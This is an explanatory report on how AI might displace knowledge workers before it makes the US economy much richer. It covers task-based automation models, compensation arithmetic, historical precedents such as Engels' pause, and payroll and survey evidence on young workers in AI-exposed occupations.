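# Who pays if AI displaces knowledge workers before it makes the economy much richer

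## What the scenario assumes

Knowledge work is paid work done mainly by handling information, such as programming, accounting, legal and administrative work, and customer service. Artificial intelligence (AI) does a growing share of it. Economists disagree about how many knowledge workers AI will displace, through layoffs or reduced hiring. They also disagree about how much richer AI will make the country, which people often treat as the same question. Economists usually measure this by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

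AI could put few or many people out of work, and it could raise income a little or a lot, which gives four possible futures. If few people lose work and income grows little, AI is one more kind of office software, and existing institutions can cope. If few lose work and income grows a lot, AI has mostly made people better at their jobs, and the argument is over how to divide the gains. If many lose work and income grows a lot, the losses are severe, but a government can compensate the losers by taxing the people who are getting much richer. In the scenario considered here, many people lose work and income barely grows. This is the hard case, because any compensation has to come out of incomes that people already have.

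*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, models the United States in 2030. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Keeping knowledge workers' total income at its no-AI level would then take transfers (public payments not made in return for work) of about 9 percent of GDP. That is roughly the size of Social Security, the US public pension, and Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. In a variant where AI raises GDP by only 7.2 percent, the same compensation would take 84 percent of the gain, leaving a little over 1 percent of GDP for everyone else. No country has ever made transfers of 9 percent of GDP in response to a technology, so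 a boom would make compensation easier to fund but wouldn't guarantee it.

Low growth can take two forms. With *delayed gains*, the large economic gains arrive years after the job losses. A government can then borrow, or pay temporary support, and rely on later growth to cover the cost. With *small gains*, growth never becomes large, and a government that borrowed in the hope of it is left with the debt. It has to redistribute existing income permanently or prevent some of the job losses. Three years in, the two cases would look much the same, with laid-off office workers and disappointing growth in both.

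### Tasks, new tasks and the labour share

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive companion to the working paper, gives the example of a nurse, who does rounds, draws blood, sorts incoming patients by urgency, charts their vital signs and orders supplies. AI cannot bathe a patient. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, and it may take over the charting and ordering, which they call automation. It also creates new tasks, such as checking how well the AI sorts patients. The nurse would still have a job, though with a different mix of tasks, while a clerk who only charted and ordered would lose theirs.

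New tasks are the main reason two centuries of machines have not left most people idle. According to Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But a comparison across 78 years does not show how long displaced typists waited for new work, or whether they got any of it. The creation of new tasks had also slowed relative to automation before today's chatbots existed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks in the United States roughly kept up with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017.

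Some technologies create almost no new tasks. Tawil describes four cashiers replaced by four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but the other three cashiers have little to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation, meaning technology just good enough to replace workers but barely cheaper or better than they were. Automated telephone menus are another example. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) reported that Acemoglu fears a future full of such tools more than he fears very powerful AI, which would at least raise output.

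The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software, company shares). When software takes over a task, the whole wage for that task moves from workers to owners, even if the task becomes only slightly cheaper. A country's income can therefore grow while its workers as a group gain nothing. Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional figure of 60 percent for the United States, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* put it at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The level depends on how the share is measured, so changes in it are safer to interpret.

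### Earlier versions of the worry

An early argument that labour-saving machinery can harm workers came from the English economist David Ricardo, who had long held that it was good for everybody. He withdrew that view as far as workers were concerned in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*). He imagined an employer who pays £13,000 a year in wages and makes £2,000 in profit. One year the employer sets half the workers to building a machine. The next year, the business produces goods worth £7,500 instead of £15,000. The profit is still £2,000, so the employer has no reason to mind, but only £5,500 is left for wages, and the workers whom the missing money used to pay are "redundant".

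Ricardo then softened the point. He wrote that he had supposed a machine that arrives suddenly, whereas real discoveries are gradual, and that the savings made possible by cheaper goods would in time fund new employment. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because he thought capital would go abroad.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that readers would soon hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. This is the most hopeful version of the delayed-gains scenario. Keynes did not estimate how long the phase would last, though its length is most of what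 matters to someone who loses a job at 50.

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual test of how long wages can lag behind output. According to the economic historian Robert Allen in *Engels’ pause* (2009), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, meaning what a wage can buy, rose by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He named the first period, which was longer than a working life, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new techniques needed a great deal of it, so the profit rate doubled and labour's share of income fell from about 60 percent to about half. Owners invested their savings from these profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for the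 new techniques and wages began to rise along with output.

Nicholas Crafts disputed much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He recalculated the rise in output per worker by Allen's own method and got 39 percent. Using newer price data, he found that the labour share did not fall between 1800 and 1860, and that profits gained mainly at the expense of landlords. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little gain for anyone to capture. He concluded that economists who want a historical case of technology cutting deep into labour's share "must look elsewhere".

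Allen and Crafts agree that real wages rose more slowly than output until about 1840, although some other wage series show workers doing considerably better. They disagree about why. Allen argues that large gains went to owners first and reached workers decades later, while Crafts argues that the gains were modest for everyone for about sixty years. This is close to the distinction between delayed and small gains. Historians are still arguing about it two centuries later, so a finance ministry can't be expected to settle it as events unfold.

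### Who expects what

Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts AI forecasters into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of office work over roughly the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Tawil also places Anton Korinek in this group. The patient, above all the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades, in large part because AI still makes odd mistakes and organisations are slow to rebuild their procedures around new tools. The excited see AI creating more work than it removes. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, consider this likely, while others, such as the labour economist David Autor, think it could happen under the right conditions.

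Tawil's map has one axis for the speed and size of the effect on jobs and another for whether workers come out ahead. It has none for national income, so no camp represents displacement that comes before large economic gains. Acemoglu, whom Tawil places among the patient, comes closest. In Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda* (2024), he said one could not rule out "the worst of all possible worlds", in which AI displaces workers without transforming anything. He expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* pointed out that scenarios Korinek has published elsewhere reach GDP growth of 18 percent in a single year. Fortune (2026) quoted Acemoglu in June as saying that very large productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI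 that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and that he doubted it was near. This part of his argument is going out of date fastest, since the models keep improving. Better models weaken the case for small gains more than the case for delayed ones, because firms still need time to reorganise around them.

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 are the most explicit attempt to connect jobs and growth, but they have no probabilities attached. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030. It does half of those tasks outright, rather than alongside a worker, and one new task appears for every two automated. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of tasks, three quarters of them outright, and one new task appears for every four automated. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of tasks, nine tenths of them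 outright, and no new tasks appear.

| United States at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
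| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |

Their group of knowledge workers is broad. It covers 62 percent of US employees, nurses and teachers included.

In the table, severe displacement appears only beside very fast growth, partly because of how the economists set up the scenarios. The scenarios differ in how fast AI advances and in how disruptive a given amount of AI is, and the economists raised both together. The table therefore does not rule out severe displacement with slower growth. When they kept the pace of the substantial scenario, took the disruption of the extreme one and assumed that new capital arrives slowly, compensation took 84 percent of the gain and total pay fell by 4.3 percent of GDP. Every setting in that variant lies within the ranges they consider elsewhere. Their standard setting generously assumes that capital arrives quickly,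 on the argument that investors all over the world finance data centres and can build them in a year or two. With slower investment, the average wage in the extreme scenario goes from 9.7 percent above its no-AI level to 9.2 percent below it.

The model also leaves out things that would make the losses worse. It has no recessions or financial crises, and lower spending by laid-off workers doesn't cause further layoffs. Someone who moves from an office to a building site immediately earns the going wage there. The model also excludes robots that do physical work, politics, and everything after 2030. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, some thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one thought the model underrated how far AI could speed up technological progress.

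Economists still agree that the matter is urgent. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released a four-sentence open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories wrote that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They named both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possible results. The letter is good evidence that economists are concerned, but it doesn't support an assumption of low growth because the signatories did not predict whether AI would bring a boom or a disappointment.

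Anyone advising a government, parliament or union first needs to know how AI could eliminate jobs before it raises incomes, and whether the figures on jobs and output show this happening. They then need to know what displaced workers lose, who else loses with them, and what public budgets could pay. Only then is it worth comparing remedies, from support for displaced workers to taxes on automation and a public share in AI profits, and asking whether each would still work if the gains came late or stayed small.

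## Working out why jobs can go before incomes rise

When a firm replaces an office worker with software, the worker loses their wage at once, but the country becomes richer only by the amount the software saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model that separates these two amounts, and much of the economics of AI and jobs is either based on that model or a criticism of it.

### The task model

In the model, an economy produces output by combining a large number of tasks. For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using capital, which includes the computers that run AI. Some tasks can be done only by people. When a new technology lets machines do some of these, firms switch wherever the machine costs less than the wage. A firm gains from switching whether the machine is 1 percent or 90 percent cheaper.

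For the country the size of that margin matters a great deal. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 3 percent of national income and does them 10 percent more cheaply. It frees resources worth 0.3 percent of income, which can go into producing something else. So:

*gain in national income ≈ share of tasks moved × cost saving*

The rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. Acemoglu (2025) used it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to reach his low productivity forecast. Walsh sets out the inputs in *A new look at the economics of AI*. AI could replace or assist people in about 20 percent of US tasks, but firms could profitably use it for only about a quarter of those within ten years, or 5 percent of all tasks. Multiplying that share by a cost saving of around 14 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over a decade.

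*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form of the model, in which every task takes an equal slice of total spending. Labour's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people do. If 3 tasks in every 100 move from people to machines, labour's share falls by 3 percentage points, whether the machines are slightly cheaper than people or almost free.

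The change in the average wage combines the two rules:

*change in average wage ≈ growth in output − share of workers' own tasks that moved*

Economists call the first term the productivity effect, because demand for everything, including labour, rises as the economy gets richer. The second is the displacement effect. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) gives a more general version, which divides both terms by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. If that number is one half, wages fall twice as much when output growth lags displacement by a given amount than if it were 1.

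### What compensation would take

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to the owners of capital. If tasks worth 3 move to AI and the stock of capital stays the same, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent.

At a cost saving of 5 percent, total income rises by 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Labour now receives 57 percent of 100.15, or 57.09, a loss of 2.91. Capital receives the other 43.06, a gain of 3.06. To compensate workers fully, a government would have to take 95 percent of what the owners gained.

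| Cost saving | Total income | Labour | Capital | Share of capital's gain needed for full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.15 | −2.91 | +3.06 | 95% |
| 14.4% | +0.43 | −2.75 | +3.19 | 86% |
| 40% | +1.20 | −2.32 | +3.52 | 66% |

The middle row uses the saving that Acemoglu gives for early generative AI in *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026). He adds that the figure is probably larger by now.

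Raising the saving from 5 to 40 percent cuts labour's loss by only a fifth. It does much more to make compensation politically easier, because the owners could compensate labour in full and keep a third of their gain instead of a twentieth.

The example assumes that each task keeps the same share of spending, so the labour share tracks the share of tasks that workers do. It also assumes that no new tasks appear and that workers own no capital, although many have pensions invested in shares. Finally, it assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work straight away, so the loss shows up as a cut of almost 5 percent in the average wage. In practice, it falls mainly on the people whose jobs disappear.

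The simple multiplication also ignores price changes. When capital is fixed and firms give it more work, capital becomes more expensive and labour becomes cheaper, which reduces the saving. In the production function that Bastani and colleagues use, AI has to start out about 12 percent cheaper than people for all 3 tasks to move. Full compensation then takes 94 percent of capital's gain, compared with 62 percent when the starting saving is 40 percent. The table is therefore close enough for planning, though if anything it makes the high-saving case look slightly worse than it is.

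### Why the timing of investment matters

Capital is unlikely to stay fixed. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, puts private investment in AI in the United States at about $286 billion in 2025. When machines take over tasks, the return on capital rises, investors build more capital, and the return falls again. The new equipment makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because there is more output for people to check, sell and organise.

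If capital in the example grows until its return is back where it began, a 5 percent cost saving leaves labour's income 0.16 higher than before AI, whereas it was 2.91 lower before capital grew. A 40 percent saving leaves it about 1.6 higher. Workers eventually receive roughly the whole value of the cost saving, because capital is plentiful again and no longer earns a higher return than it did before AI.

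At a 40 percent saving, workers need about a year and a half of the later gains to make up for each year of early losses. At 5 percent, they need eighteen years. A union that accepts displacement now in return for higher wages later is making a reasonable bet at 40 percent but a bad one at 5 percent, and its members may retire before the higher wages arrive.

This long-run result also explains why forecasts of gross domestic product can mislead. With the 5 percent saving, output in the example eventually rises by about 5.5 percent, but only because the capital stock has grown by 13 percent. The investors who paid for that capital keep the return on it. If they live abroad, the country's residents are better off by only 0.16 percent.

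Bastani and colleagues find the same pattern on a larger scale. In their main scenario for the European Union, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, initially cutting the cost of those tasks by 20 percent. Output grows by 12 percent, but the savings explain only about one percentage point of that growth. Wages rise in this scenario but fall when the economists hold capital fixed.

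Which version applies depends on how quickly capital arrives. Korinek and colleagues assumed that investors can build data centres within a year or two, while in Allen's account of the industrial revolution capital took decades to arrive. Data centres do go up fast, but firms also need new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised departments, which take longer to put in place and don't show up in the investment figures.

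### Paying for reorganisation first

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that a technology with many uses, such as steam power, electricity or AI, pays off only after firms have rebuilt their work around it. Firms must redesign processes, train people and develop managers who understand the new system. National accounts mostly miss these investments, so in the early years staff spend time on work that isn't counted as output, and productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the investments begin to raise output, and productivity looks better than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs like a J, which gives the pattern its name.

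The dip can last a long time. Factories took about a generation to rearrange their layouts around electric motors. The effect can also be large. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted US data for the unrecorded investments that went with computers and software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

If that were the full explanation, the gains would already exist, unmeasured, in better-organised firms. Displaced workers would still have no wage, but the country would be building wealth that could later pay for compensation.

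For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that after adopting AI, factories at first became less productive, held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Short-run profits also fell, according to the Census Bureau's abstract of the paper.

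Within these individual businesses, displacement comes before the gains. MIT Sloan, the business school, summarises the same research as a temporary fall in performance followed by stronger growth in output, revenue and employment. However, the strong growth comes only from firms that get through the initial losses, and a worker whom the factory let go during the dip has no claim on a job there afterwards.

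These were factories using industrial AI before chatbots became common, so the length of their dip is a poor guide to how long one would last in a law firm or an insurer. Evidence on larger companies is thinner. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that profit margins at big American companies outside the technology sector followed a J-curve, shrinking in early adoption, then stabilising and rising. Technology companies showed no clear J-curve. The study compares companies at different stages of adoption, and those that expected to benefit most may have adopted AI most heavily, so the later rise in margins probably overstates AI's benefit.

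The J-curve is a theory of delayed gains, and it gives no support to the idea that the gains will stay small.

### Losing jobs that paid above the market rate

So far the country as a whole has always gained at least a little, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2025 paper describes a way it could lose.

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. The employer may pay extra to keep staff motivated, a union may have bargained for higher pay, or a licensing rule may limit who can do the work. High pay for a scarce skill isn't a rent, because another employer would pay the same for it.

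Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler £40,000, and the handler's best alternative job would pay £30,000. An AI system can do the work for £36,000, so the insurer switches and saves £4,000. The handler takes the other job and loses £10,000. The economy is £6,000 poorer, because it now uses £36,000 worth of equipment and electricity on a task the handler could have done by giving up £30,000 worth of work elsewhere. The switch still makes sense for the insurer, but even a tax that took its entire £4,000 gain would not cover the handler's loss.

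Firms save the most by replacing workers whose pay includes a rent, so they tend to automate those jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on US data from 1980 to 2016. Within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where one would expect to find jobs that pay rents. On average, the jobs that automation removed had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) by 3 percent, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent over the 36 years.

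These findings may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, the estimates treat excess pay as fixed. If claims handlers accepted £35,000 to keep their jobs, the insurer would have no reason to switch and the waste would disappear, although the handlers would still be worse off. Second, the period studied includes welding robots and clerical software, which mostly affected people without university degrees. It is unclear whether office pay contains as much rent. Licensed professions and large employers with generous pay scales are plausible places to look for it, and they employ many knowledge workers.

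Unlike the J-curve, this mechanism would keep gains small even after firms had finished reorganising, and the losses would stay with the exposed groups. In the model, workers who lose tasks can spread the damage to other groups by competing for other tasks, but workers who lose a rent can't pass on that loss.

### Cutting staff before the software works

The task model assumes that a firm replaces people once a machine can do their work more cheaply. Some firms appear to be cutting staff earlier, in the hope that machines will soon reach that point. The cost saving in the formula is then zero or negative. Workers lose their wages, the remaining staff take on their work or it goes undone, and income falls until machines can do the work more cheaply. The laid-off workers also spend less, so other businesses lose income too.

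*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 80 percent of companies reported reducing their workforce. The reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their jobs, thousands of company financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They found that staff attitudes to AI were among the best predictors of whether a firm became more productive with it, and that layoffs in the name of AI, which they called "a self-defeating strategy", worsened those attitudes.

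The Gartner result has several possible explanations. Firms may have cut staff too early, or the cuts may have been sound but not yet produced benefits, as the J-curve would predict. Firms in trouble may also be more likely to cut staff and to earn poor returns.

AI may also have had little to do with the job cuts. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* argues that AI is becoming a fashionable excuse for layoffs. It also describes Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer company that announced 2,500 job cuts, as already using AI agents in place of workers in its finance department. A firm can replace some workers with AI and also use AI as an excuse for other cuts. Jobs that a company would have cut anyway shouldn't be counted as lost to AI, and the people who held them need ordinary unemployment support instead of a policy on automation.

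A firm that cuts too many jobs too early should in principle be able to correct the mistake by hiring again. This seems easier with experienced staff than with beginners. *Don't hide behind AI to trim your belly fat*, a blog post by the analyst firm Horses for Sources and so a weak source, reasonably points out that entry-level jobs also train future senior staff. A firm that stops hiring juniors for three years because it expects AI to do their work can't later hire people with three years' experience whom nobody trained.

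### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

The arithmetic above depends on AI being only a little cheaper than people, but AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

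If that applied to whole jobs, an AI system that costs the same as a worker today would be 92 percent cheaper in a year. In a worked example using Bastani and colleagues' production function, the average wage does not fall if AI starts out about 83 percent cheaper than people, even if nobody builds any new capital. On this view, the so-so automation that Acemoglu describes would last only a few months for each automated task.

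Prices probably won't fall that fast for the work firms buy. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and level of performance. All of these declines are steep, so the differences between them hardly matter to the argument about jobs.

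The share of a task's cost that goes on AI matters more. Suppose a report costs £100 when a person writes it and £95 when AI does, of which £20 is for the AI and £75 is for somebody to give it the right documents, check the result and take responsibility for it. After a 13-fold fall in the price of AI the report costs £76.54, and after another it costs £75.12. The saving rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent and stops there. It grows further only when the AI becomes reliable enough for the firm to pay for less checking. Better models do make that happen, but there is no reason to expect lawyers or auditors to feel able to stop checking at the same rate as computing gets cheaper.

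Falling prices also make more tasks worth automating each year. The newest tasks to switch are always the ones where AI has only just become cheaper than a person. So a country can have large savings on the work it automated some time ago, but so-so automation and fresh layoffs each year in the newly automated tasks. The average saving still improves, which helps with compensation. Falling prices are a strong reason to expect that gains won't stay small in work that needs little checking, such as routine customer enquiries, but a much weaker one for work that a person has to sign off.

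### What the low estimate leaves out

Critics of Acemoglu's forecast also object more broadly that it counts only two of the four ways his framework allows AI to raise output. It includes AI taking over tasks and helping people with tasks they keep, but omits AI improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks. Improving what machines already do, which economists call deepening, can raise output a lot. In the late nineteenth century, electricity and better steelmaking largely improved processes that were already mechanical, and growth was rapid. Deepening also displaces nobody directly, since a better copying machine, to use an example from Acemoglu and Restrepo, takes no task away from a person.

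Acemoglu set deepening aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier digital technology automated. But once AI has taken over a task, every later fall in the price of AI is deepening. The objections about prices and deepening are therefore largely the same, and they make a permanent 0.7 percent hard to defend. They matter less for the early years, because AI has to take over a task, and a worker has to lose it, before later improvements can count as deepening.

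The omission of new tasks matters more for workers. In the worked example, if one new human task appears for every two that AI takes, the labour share falls by 1.5 points instead of 3, and labour's loss at a 5 percent saving halves to about 1.4. If new tasks fully replace those AI takes, the loss disappears. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could be worth more than the cost savings he counts, but replies that nothing guarantees them. *Not All Is Well with AI* argues that technology companies make their money by selling automation to large firms, that they know too little about particular trades to build tools for the people in them, and that governments subsidise equipment more generously than training. Recent history supports him on this point, since his earlier work with Restrepo found that new tasks lagged automation in the three decades before 2017.

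Acemoglu's estimate is more open to challenge on scientific discovery. Walsh reports that Acemoglu said it would change considerably if AI affected a larger share of tasks within the decade, or if models became better at discovering new materials, drugs and services. Either could happen sooner than he assumed in his paper, which was based on the tools of 2023. New drugs would still have to go through trials and new materials would have to be put into production, so discoveries would raise incomes some years after the layoffs had started.

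Yango reaches a much more optimistic result with a different model. The change in wages is again a productivity effect minus a displacement effect, but AI is a separate kind of capital that replaces people in some tasks and makes their labour more valuable overall. Better AI raises the average wage unless labour and AI are very close substitutes, closer than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from earlier technologies, which could rarely do most of an office job. The model also has a single kind of worker, so it can't show a typist losing while a surgeon gains. Yango's result is a good reason to doubt that AI must lower the average wage, but it leaves open what happens to people whose own tasks AI takes over.

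## Measuring how many knowledge workers AI has displaced

The simplest way to count displaced workers is to ask people. In summer 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), while 9 percent thought AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of that sample is fewer than 40 people, so sampling error alone could put the true share between about 2 and 4 percent. People who lose a job also rarely know the whole reason, and the question misses graduates who were never hired.

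Economists estimate displacement indirectly. They choose a measure of which occupations AI can affect, find data on jobs in those occupations, compare them with jobs that AI barely affects, and check whether the difference predates the tools. Studies that reach opposite results usually differ in one of these steps.

### Setting up the test

An occupation's exposure is the extent to which AI can do its tasks or people already use AI for them. A common scale, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, scores the tasks in each American occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

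A high score means only that AI could speed up the work. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, give the example of authorising drug refills, which scores 1 although they had never observed the company's model, Claude, doing it. In March 2026 they proposed a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work in significant amounts. Tasks that Claude does outright get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. Models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered 33 percent. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposure.

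The measures are biased because observed exposure reflects what one company's customers do, and the 2023 scale reflects what people thought models could do early that year. They also rank some jobs differently. A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure, so researchers can find that exposed workers are doing well or badly depending on whether they count clerks as exposed. High exposure also doesn't mean that a job will disappear. Massenkoff and McCrory cite an earlier attempt to identify jobs that firms could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

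The next choice is the data, and each kind suits a different question.

| Data | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Hiring and departures by age and occupation, month by month | Cover only one payroll company's customers |
| Household surveys | People who are out of work and want a job | Too few respondents for small groups |
| Job adverts | Early changes in what employers want | Firms post adverts that they never fill |
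| Unemployment insurance claims | Layoffs | Leave out people who have not yet had a job |
| Government registers | Nearly everyone's jobs and pay | Arrive late and rarely record who uses AI |

Suppose researchers find that jobs for young programmers fell by 5 percent while jobs for young electricians grew by 5 percent. The 10-point difference measures AI's effect only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check earlier years. If employment in the two groups was already diverging in 2019 or 2021, something other than chatbots was contributing to the difference.

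### Young workers on American payrolls

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, has tracked its records with two Stanford colleagues since 2025. The August 2026 version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

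Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

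The shortfall came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. Most of the people who lost out never got a first job in the field, so they have no redundancy notice and usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

Job losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished these uses with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation (roughly the gap between an average occupation and a clearly above-average one). The difference shrank with each older age group. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations where people used AI more as an assistant.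 AI may affect young workers more because it reproduces book knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, better than it reproduces experience.

The 19 percent figure is less solid than it looks. On a related measure, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap unchanged, but adjusting for its share of graduates cuts the gap to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the graduate adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether researchers should make this adjustment depends on why graduates have had a bad few years. It removes an error if the cause is something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it removes part of the effect they are looking for if AI is hurting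 graduates by doing graduate work.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, where the true figure could be zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find the discrepancy mainly in education, health care and public administration, and attribute part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. They describe their results as early indicators that don't establish cause.

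The comparison may also count the same person twice. A would-be junior analyst who takes a warehouse job instead lowers the total for exposed jobs and raises the total for the others. Workers in the sample did not switch between groups more often than before, but someone whose first job is at the warehouse would not be recorded as switching. The 19 percent figure may therefore exaggerate how many jobs are missing, though it still fairly measures how far young people's prospects in exposed occupations have fallen behind.

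### Unemployment, graduates and registers

Household surveys come closer to measuring harm, because they record whether people want work and can't find it. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who have no exposure. The difference in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point in that difference, so it would have caught what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. It could miss a rise of half a point.

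The share of people aged 22 to 25 who start a job in an occupation exposed to AI each month has fallen by about half a percentage point, while the share starting in unexposed ones has stayed at about 2 percent. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs has been 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Workers over 25 show no such fall. Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations has still stayed flat. This is possible because the survey lists no occupation for people looking for a first job, and people who go back to university aren't counted as unemployed.

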